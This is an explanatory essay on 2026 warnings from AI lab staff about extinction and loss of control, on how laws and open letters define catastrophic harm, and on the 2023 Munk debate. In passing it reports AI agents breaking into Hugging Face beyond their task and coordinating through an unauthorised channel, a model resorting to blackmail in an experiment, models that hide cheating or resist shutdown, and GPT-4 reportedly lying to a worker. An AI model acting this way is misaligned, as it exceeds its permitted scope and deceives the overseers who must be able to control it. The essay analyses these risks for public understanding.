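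Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman pointed out for CNN that little of this was new. Anthropic's own founders had left OpenAI over similar worries. But the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views for Coxon's thread, 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the audience had changed more than the message, because by September people had read about AI agents breaking into Hugging Face and about OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics, and were readier to believe AI might be dangerous.

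### What each of them claimed

| Speaker | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, on what AI builders believe | AI kills "us all" | by the end of the decade | none | "could" |
| Coxon, *Wall Street Journal* | events slip beyond human control | by the end of 2027 | none | "could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | the next decade | none | above 10% |
| Marks, on what AI developers believe | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | the next few years | none | "could" |
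| Christiano | permanent loss of control | none | superintelligence without more robust alignment | "I expect" |
| Christiano | most people die | none | control already lost | "could" |
| Christiano | risk, apparently of losing control | one year; three years | none | 4%; 15% |

Hubinger was the only one of the four who gave a probability of extinction. Coxon and Marks were reporting what other people believe, and "could" is consistent with a chance of 1% or 50%. The "similarly bad outcomes" that Marks mentions in brackets presumably include futures in which people survive but have no control over what happens to them. Someone could share his view and expect most of the danger to come from those futures.

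Christiano's figures describe a broader outcome than Hubinger's over a much shorter time. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year if the yearly risk is constant. Christiano's 4% for the first year and 15% for three years imply about 6% in each of the second and third years. The two men may still agree, since Hubinger gave only a lower limit and Christiano doesn't assume that everyone dies when control is lost. If a third of such cases ended in extinction, Christiano's 15% would include a 5% risk of extinction within three years.

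Christiano has become more worried about the near future. In 2023 he gave a 15% chance, with no date, that AI systems built by humans would take over. His new 15% covers three years. One reason he gave is that AI may be able to do all AI research within several months to several years, after which six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the past decade has. Another is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he thought recent incidents had shown that agents trained this way may undermine human control in practice as well as in theory. He added that the numbers roughly express how big he thinks the problem is and did not come from a model.

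It's harder to tell whether he expects more deaths. In 2023, cases in which most people die made up half of his takeover probability, but he gave no such breakdown in 2026. His view of how a takeover would happen does seem to have changed. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the most likely way for us to die was not AI that "comes out of the blue", but he now takes a sudden acceleration seriously.

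### Low risk now, high risk later

Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", the British radio station Gaydio reported. He was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself, which he said "is happening faster than we thought". According to the Italian security site Red Hot Cyber, he added this in a later post to clarify the first.

The remark qualifies the warning but doesn't withdraw it. If present models are fairly safe and the ten-year risk is above 10%, most of that risk must come from systems that don't exist yet. Hubinger had also endorsed a similar view before the controversy, or at least helped to check it. He was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's deployed models would,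 by acting on misaligned aims, contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

Coxon made the same distinction. He told CNN that the models' current abilities scared him less than the idea of using AI to make AI more intelligent. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race will "skip steps in the oversight process".

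### What the headlines did to the claims

VandeHei and Allen opened their report with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI "could destroy humans this decade". Coxon had used that time span, but Hubinger meant the ten years to 2036 and Marks the next few years. Paddo also applied Hubinger's 10% figure to "this decade". This makes Hubinger's claim much more alarming, because at a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years is only about 4% by the end of 2030. Later in the report, VandeHei and Allen wrote that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's "next few years" or Christiano's "very near term".

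Some editors also presented warnings about other outcomes as warnings of extinction. The news site Semafor covered Christiano's statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), although he had written about losing control and about most people dying. Another headline on the same statement, *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of 'catastrophic' loss of control*, reposted by the German news site AInauten, kept close to his words. Zeteo listed Jason Wolfe of OpenAI among nine experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon". Wolfe had written that he didn't know his probabilities for "literal extinction", only that AI could go badly for humanity in a number of ways.

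The summary above *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) also added a condition to Hubinger's figure, describing it as the risk "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had attached no such condition, and his figure presumably allows for whatever safeguards he expects people to build. If it applied only to a world without them, his overall estimate could be much lower. The headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%", though Maxwell quoted him correctly in the article.

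Other mistakes were about who had said what. In *Shut It Down* (2026), the South African site Briefly called Hubinger a former employee, which made it look as though two people had quit. In a PBS NewsHour transcript carried by the public television station TPT, the presenter Geoff Bennett seems to have attributed the 10% figure to Coxon, though he did explain that the fear was about a much more capable future system and not a murderous chatbot. Reporters could make that distinction even in a short article. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* gave both the low present risk and the figure above 10% near the top.

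### Do senior staff say less in public than in private?

Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears them express fear in private. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame" had become common inside the companies. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) points out that nobody outside the companies can verify what he heard.

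Several people in a position to know supported part of the claim. Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic and used to work at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. VandeHei and Allen had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". These accounts are decent evidence that the fear is real and fairly widespread, but they don't show that the same people understate it to the press.

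Showing that someone at a company softened their public estimate to sound sensible would require their private and public statements about the same outcome. Hinton gave both private and public estimates in 2024, but he no longer worked at a company, and he had lowered the public one to account for other people's opinions, not to sound sensible. Christiano may be a closer case. Readers who discussed his statement online thought he had softened his tone because he was becoming a director. But he still published a 15% risk over three years, which is very alarming even if he did soften his tone.

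There is also evidence against Coxon. Gizmodo reported that, by his own account, he was not revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, and he told Axios that serious leaders are "on record" about the potential for extinction. Staff also sometimes have reason to make a danger more vivid. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment science team, who said that an experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people".

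Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" is also broader than his evidence. He said that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. Lambert believes that many employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority, and the colleagues who replied on X were not a random sample. Coxon's claim about softened language is plausible for some senior people, but nobody has measured how common such softening is.

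### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was about to go public, possibly at a valuation of $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public-relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing. According to the marketing theory, a company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors how powerful it is, and may be inviting regulation that smaller competitors can't afford.

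Coxon answered that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Employees must stay six months before they own their shares outright, and he had left after four. He still has shares in OpenAI, but his posts criticised OpenAI too. This answers the charge against him fairly well, but not the charge against Hubinger and Marks, who were still working for Anthropic. Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared, though readers can't verify this.

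Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere but that the publicity was partly planned. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also told advocacy groups in advance. But people who want attention for a cause ordinarily prepare their announcements, so the planning isn't evidence that Anthropic organised the publicity. It would also be odd for the company to promote itself with a statement that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

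### Critics who doubted the danger itself

*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop". The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company and would move the rest by the end of September. Michael therefore had reasons to be unsympathetic, though Anthropic's staff also had reasons to sound important. His label doesn't help anyone judge whether the 10% risk estimate is too high.

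The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more substantial objection. His first article, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, attacked the employees' conduct and argued that people who believe what Hubinger believes are admitting to building a weapon of mass destruction. A day later, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* argued that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. If he is right, Hubinger's figure is far too high, because it includes the chance that superintelligence arrives. Christiano's claim would be unaffected, because he said only what he expects if somebody builds it.

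Lambert considers complete extinction so unlikely that "it isn't worth discussing", but he takes seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or biological threats. He complains that people who talk about existential risk mean very different things by it, and credits Hubinger for writing plainly about AI killing all humans. His main disagreement is about self-improvement. He expects AI to speed up some parts of AI research while other parts, such as human decisions about how to allocate computing power, hold it back, so that progress continues without a runaway acceleration.

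A reader replied that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had already escaped control without any self-improvement, and had known that the attack was outside their task. This is a good answer to the view that loss of control requires superintelligence, but it gives little support to the claim about extinction, because the developers regained control and nobody died. Lambert and Hubinger disagree mostly about how far the technology will advance in the next ten years, and what today's models have done can't settle that question.

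### Hinton, Bengio and the politicians

Hinton appeared on the BBC that week. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the interviewer asked whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, and that Hinton called 10% not unreasonable. The article's opening summary, however, says he believes the chance is more than 10%. The ten-year span came from the question, as is often the case with Hinton's numbers. He was probably agreeing that the danger is serious and had not worked out a new estimate.

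Bengio replied to Coxon's resignation on 9 September without endorsing a figure. He said that scientists at the leading companies often see a model's risks months before the public can use it, so society needs to hear from them. Two days later he wrote on his blog that today's systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to do serious harm, and that recent incidents showed them planning over days or weeks. He also suspected that companies' attempts to correct misaligned AI were partly hiding the problem, by rewarding systems that cheat without getting caught. This last warning is more specific than Coxon's and easier to investigate, since researchers can test whether a model has learned to hide its cheating.

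Politicians mostly reacted to the word "extinction". In Britain the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. In Washington Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Members of both parties in Congress were already promoting bills to restrict AI, but on 14 September President Trump spoke out strongly against the growing calls for regulation. Lambert worried that the episode would push people to the extremes, lead some to dismiss all talk of safety as hysteria, and leave little room for those who fear AI disasters but not extinction.

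### What happened to the claims by December

Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and set out how Anthropic would go on building AI. The conclusion paddo drew from this, that the two had never really disagreed about the facts, goes a little too far, because agreeing with most of what Coxon wrote doesn't commit Amodei to the claim of extinction by the end of the decade or to Hubinger's 10%. But Amodei didn't treat the warning as absurd, and his disagreement with Coxon seems to be largely about whether a company that sees the danger should keep building AI.

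None of the four appears to have withdrawn a claim by early December. Hubinger's later post on present models is the only real qualification, and it leaves his estimate unchanged. Coxon kept giving interviews and said in one that AI development "doesn't look that different" from science fiction such as *Terminator*. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, as CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* reported. In November, its critics gathered signatures for a public statement against the company.

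## How open letters, laws and company rules define the harm

The critics' statement of November 2026 does not mention extinction, although one of its supporters, the Center for AI Safety, had published the best-known warning of extinction from AI three years earlier. The public letters of those years, read in order, seem to show alarm fading. American state laws from the same period seem to show this even more strongly, because they treat an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures a few dozen people.

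Open letters, laws and company rules are better evidence than interviews in one way, since many people accepted the exact wording and no interviewer chose it. But a signature or a vote shows only which wording people could agree on, and some of them may have believed something stronger.

### The letters from 2023 to 2026

The statement of May 2023 is a single sentence. Its signers agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) shows. They included Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Anthropic leaders Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

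The sentence specifies an outcome but no probability, time span or cause. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and at 80% could both sign it. So could someone who fears terrorists with AI-designed viruses but doesn't expect AI to seize power. In their introduction, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote that they wanted to "open up discussion" and that people find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks. They apparently chose to name extinction because it was hard to talk about, not because the signers all thought it likely. Pollsters have since put the same sentence to the public.

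In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that development will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The demand itself does not specify a harm, so someone worried only about jobs could sign it without expecting AI to kill anyone. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists concerns starting with economic displacement, followed by lost civil liberties, national security risks and "even the possibility of human extinction". The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* has a similar list, also ending with extinction. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which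 presented the statement as building on the centre's own letter of 2023.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the next large letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They warned of a real risk that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". At least three signatories, Dario Amodei, Kaplan and Olah, had endorsed a sentence about extinction in 2023 and now endorsed one about control. The text left much open, and signatories described different stakes in their personal comments below it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Christian Ryan of Anthropic called a US-supported effort "existential" for the liberties of the free world and for prosperity.

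*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, refers to AI that improves itself and "could concentrate power and escape human control", but doesn't mention deaths. It attributes this warning to Anthropic, so people can sign the statement without agreeing that the warning is correct. They commit themselves only to the view that Anthropic gives the warning and races ahead anyway.

That wording suited an unusually mixed group, which the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls a "rare coalition". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) singles out Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who argues for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Hendrycks, who had put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023, also signed it. He and Verdon probably could not agree on a sentence about how likely extinction is.

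### What three American states call catastrophic

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most powerful models will contribute materially to one of two harms. The first is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The second is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Either must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

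- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

People often shorten this definition to "fifty deaths", but it also covers 51 serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage in which nobody gets hurt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* simplifies it differently, listing casualties, help with weapons, unsupervised crime by the model and evasion of control as separate risks. In the statute, the last three are ways of causing the harm. A model that evades its developer's control but could not plausibly hurt many people or destroy much property therefore poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

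An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50.

New York made the same change after its governor had signed the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026. The first text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people", or at least $1 billion in damages. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced this term with California's "catastrophic risk". The amended text from the New York State Senate sets the threshold at "more than fifty people"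 or more than $1 billion, and adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

Amendments to New York's law halved the number of casualties an event must cause for the law to apply, but weakened the law in other ways. They removed a ban on deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. A law's casualty threshold is therefore a poor guide to how worried legislators were.

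Illinois adopted California's figures. The Senate's version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the threshold at more than 50 people harmed or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to those of the other two states.

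### Two meanings of losing control

All three states also require companies to report "critical safety incidents", some of which are much smaller. For example, "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" counts even if only one person is injured. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for a vastly larger harm, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. This is close to permanent disempowerment but less severe, because people with no clear path to regaining control might still regain it. The 2026 edition uses the term in this sense when it finds that present systems can't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at several things, including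 planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down.

The attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control in the everyday sense, but it doesn't contradict that finding. OpenAI's agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Assuming that nobody was physically hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, such an attack would be reportable under California's definitions only if the agents had deceived their developer to defeat its controls or monitoring. The deception would also need to have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and to have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's first version would have covered the attack more plainly, because it included any model "autonomously engaging in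 behavior other than at the request of a user" if the incident was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

### European rules and company frameworks

The European Union's AI Act defines its broadest category of harm, the "systemic risk" of a general-purpose model, partly by possible effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", and sets no minimum number of deaths. The code of practice of July 2025, which companies may follow to show that they comply with the Act, singles out four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Under the Act, one death is enough for a "serious incident", and some lesser harms also qualify.

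AI companies have used larger numbers in their own rules. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. It counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

OpenAI has changed how its Preparedness Framework defines the harm it covers. The December 2023 version covered hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the death or severe harm of "many individuals", and explicitly included existential risk. The April 2025 version switched to the term "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and its definition no longer mentions existential risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published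 in 2024, also refers to severe harm, but doesn't give a number.

These frameworks tie safeguards to a model's capabilities because a company can't wait for thousands of deaths before it acts. Senator Scott Wiener's office noted in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it could create a new route to severe harm, whether or not it has hurt anybody. SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. OpenAI may therefore have to assess the same model against two definitions, one starting at thousands of casualties and the other at 51.

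### The thresholds compared

| Document | Term | Smallest number of people | Damage that also qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | critical safety incident, through loss of control | one death or injury | none |
| EU AI Act | serious incident | one death | serious harm to property, with no sum given |
| California, New York (amended) and Illinois laws | catastrophic risk | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion |
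| New York law as first signed | critical harm | 100 deaths or serious injuries | at least $1 billion |
| Anthropic policy, 2023 | catastrophic risk | thousands of deaths, as an example | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | severe harm | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Forecasting studies | global catastrophe | more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million | none |
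| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | extinction | everyone | none |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | systemic risk | no number | no sum |
| Google DeepMind framework, 2024 | severe harm | no number | no sum |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | loss of control | no number | none |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | none in the demand itself | no number | none |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, 2026 | concentrated power, escape from human control | no number | none |

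Human extinction would cause roughly 160 million times as many casualties as an event with 51. But every number in the table is a minimum, so the state laws don't exclude extinction. A model that helped someone release a virus capable of killing everyone would easily meet California's definition.

These definitions are more likely to miss a catastrophe without casualties, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment, which may involve no single incident and no damaged property. The three states also exclude risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", which would leave out some ways AI could help a government concentrate power.

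### Did extinction fall out of favour?

Apart from the order of the letters, the evidence mostly doesn't fit the explanation that people stopped taking extinction seriously after 2023, leaving lawmakers with less reason to write laws about it. Anthropic's leaders signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and four months later their company published a policy that gave thousands of deaths as its example of harm. They are unlikely to have lost interest in extinction in that time. The superintelligence statement still listed extinction among its concerns in October 2025, a month after SB 53 became law.

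In September 2026 Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. The dangers it listed included models that resist shutdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). But the Future of Life Institute quotes a 2025 remark that Anthropic is mostly worried about "threats to the lives of millions of people". A few million deaths would fall far short of a global catastrophe in the forecasters' sense. The company's representatives have evidently described different scales of harm to different audiences without dropping the largest.

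The legislators have also expressed concern about harm far greater than the threshold in their laws. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five sponsors of the three laws asked the companies on 3 September to agree on a slower pace of development that outsiders could verify. They wrote that if researchers can't reliably stop models from going rogue, "the essential systems that keep our society running are at risk". The failure of those systems would be far worse than an incident that injures 51 people. The sponsors did not mention extinction, so their statement isn't evidence that they fear it.

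### Events that somebody can observe

The better explanation is that legal duties need terms that officials and courts can check against evidence, such as "single incident", "foreseeable" and "materially contribute". New York's first version had the most demanding test, for cases in which another person used a model to do harm. The harm counted as the developer's only if its activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. After human extinction, there would be no attorney general to bring a case or court to apply this test.

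This explanation needs refining, because the laws mostly don't punish companies for deaths. New York's attorney general can seek penalties even if no one has been hurt, when a large developer fails to publish its safety framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own rules. Legislators could have required companies to publish an assessment of extinction risk alone, and an official could have checked whether they did.

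A law that covered only extinction would probably have achieved little. A company could reply that its present models can't cause extinction, and the International AI Safety Report would partly support that reply. If the law instead covers models that could contribute to an attack that injures 51 people, the company has to test for abilities that today's models may already have. Small incidents can also provide early evidence about larger dangers. California's legislators wrote that prompt reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

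Legal rules can still target extinction, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) show in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They are mainly concerned with AI that could permanently disempower people, an outcome they think would plausibly lead to extinction. They set aside dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons and wars, which might be unprecedented catastrophes but "humanity can probably survive".

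Their proposal's main restrictions depend on computing power, not on casualties. Countries would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The three state laws apply only to models above 10²⁶, a hundred times the proposed limit. Computing power is a practical trigger for rules against a disaster that nobody would survive to investigate, because inspectors can track chips and check how companies use them before anything goes wrong. The disadvantage is that the limit would also stop the training of models that have not caused a catastrophe. By the proposal's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

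Anthropic's prospectus also fits this explanation. It is a legal document, but its purpose is to warn investors, and a company can warn of an existential risk without anyone having to establish later that the event happened. Lawmakers who require reports of actual harm have to define the harm so that someone can establish that it happened.

Officials can count 100 casualties as easily as 50, so the need for observable events doesn't explain the choice of 50, which forecasters have also used. In New York, the governor and legislators negotiated an amended law with the same number that California already had.

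## How audiences respond to debates, talks and wording

Voting before and after a debate can, in principle, show opinions changing in a way that an open letter or a law can't, because the audience answers the same question twice and only hears the arguments in between. The best-known such vote on AI risk took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction.

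The Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, sold out Roy Thomson Hall for a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists the speakers). Bengio argued for the motion with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead that spring's call for a pause in AI training. LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

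### The arguments in Toronto

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four before they went on stage, and The Hub published the transcripts. Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people who clear a rainforest for money drive its species extinct as a by-product. A would-be mass murderer might give orders to an obedient superintelligence. Or companies, armies and governments run by AI might outcompete those run by humans, until people were neither needed nor in control. He called losing control the first step towards a species' extinction.

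Bengio was most worried about misuse. He thought it "almost certain" that once AI smarter than people is easy to obtain, somebody malicious or misguided would give it instructions that could lead to a major catastrophe. Like Hinton, he thought an AI system's subgoals could include keeping itself running, and he added that they could also include controlling its surroundings, including people. He thought GPT-4, then the leading model, was not dangerous by itself. But he would have worried even if smarter systems were 20 years away, because people had done so little about climate change in several decades.

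LeCun compared making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which nobody could have done in 1930 but engineers later did extremely well. He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than humans, test them in isolation and improve them gradually. He thought they wouldn't build AI if they couldn't make it safe, just as engineers gave up on nuclear-powered cars after the 1950s. That example is only partly reassuring, because governments built thousands of nuclear weapons in the same period, under the kind of competitive pressure that Tegmark described. According to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's automatic summary of the recording, Tegmark objected on stage that step-by-step refinement works for weaker technologies but not for one as powerful as superhuman AI.

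Mitchell doubted that such AI was coming in the foreseeable future. She thought the systems of 2023 had no desires of their own and that people project human qualities on to anything that uses language. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. She looked into it and found that a human had guided the model with prompts and done all the typing. She thought only misuse could plausibly cause an existential disaster, and even then she expected society's many layers of institutions and technology to withstand the damage. Resilience is a better argument against extinction than against catastrophe, since a society can survive an attack that kills millions of people.

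LeCun and Mitchell disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible and that engineers would keep it under control, while Mitchell thought it was too remote to plan for. Audience members who were persuaded by LeCun's view of the technology therefore had a reason to doubt Mitchell's.

### What they meant by "existential"

Griffiths told his guests that an existential risk means either the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it never returns to its earlier course. Mitchell, in her interview, described it as "something that's going to essentially kill off all of humanity". Tegmark's scenario of lost competition could meet Griffiths's definition even if nobody died, but it would meet Mitchell's only if it ended in extinction.

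According to Video Highlight's summary, during the debate Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition, which includes disasters that people survive, and the speakers discussed whether AI that killed 1% of humanity would qualify. The audience had already voted once by then, some probably on whether AI could kill everyone and others on whether it could do enormous harm. Anyone who adopted the wider definition partway through could have changed sides without changing their beliefs about AI.

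The motion also gave no probability. Tegmark told the audience, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun answered that the risk was negligible. The forum post *Munk Debate on AI* cites this exchange as a sign that the debate wasn't really about the motion. Both men would be right if the risk were one in a million. By Tegmark's standard, LeCun should have voted for the motion, because he compared the danger to an asteroid wiping us out, which is a tiny risk but not zero.

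One of the few numbers from the debate was first reported for the wrong claim. In a table of the four positions, Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, initially gave Bengio's probability of an existential disaster as 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote in to correct this. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands at a workshop rather than Bengio's own estimate. Most of the researchers there knew little or nothing about AI safety.

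The speakers also had different periods and conditions in mind. Mitchell wouldn't guess what AI might be like in 500 years, so her "no" covered only the foreseeable future, whereas the motion had no end date. LeCun was estimating the risk that would remain after developers had made their systems safe. Bengio was talking about the danger that makes this work necessary, and he pointed out on stage that proposing solutions to a safety problem means accepting that there is one. LeCun made one dated prediction in his interview, betting that within five years developers would abandon language models like ChatGPT, which he called "intrinsically unsafe", for systems that are easier to control. As of December 2026, with a year and a half to go, language models still power the leading products.

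The speakers also argued about policy. Tegmark wanted a pause, and Mitchell feared that talk of extinction could deprive humanity of some of AI's benefits. A listener who thought the danger was real but a pause was foolish had no obvious way to vote. *Munk Debate on AI* suggests that a motion on slowing down AI research, or on releasing the most advanced models openly, would have divided the speakers more clearly.

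### A swing of three points

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. The audience began 67% in favour of the motion and 33% against, and 92% were prepared to change their minds. The voting system failed after the closing speeches, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being and promised ticket-holders a ballot by email. The recording also shows a closing result of 61% to 39%, which may have come from the few votes that got through. The organisers' tally after the email ballot, which a reader copied under von Wendt's post, was 64% to 36%.

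The swing is weak evidence that anyone won. As von Wendt noted, nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email. If 500 had answered and were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four points either way, larger than the swing. The respondents were probably not a random sample, since people who felt strongly about the debate were more likely to reply the next day. Von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, counted the raised hands visible behind the stage and got nearly a tie, so the real swing may have been larger. In the email poll, a clear majority still favoured the motion.

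A notice from Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but the vote shows a net change of three percentage points. People who moved in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If the same people voted both times, perhaps 3% went from yes to no and nobody else switched. The totals would be identical if 36% had gone from yes to no while all of the original opponents, 33% of the audience, went the other way. Anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience may therefore have changed sides.

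Von Wendt tentatively suggests that the swing occurred because Mitchell's outright dismissal made LeCun look like the moderate on the stage, which drew undecided listeners towards him. Hearing two pairs of distinguished scientists contradict each other may also push people towards even odds, whatever the arguments, which would produce a small fall from the initial 67%.

### The Harvard talk

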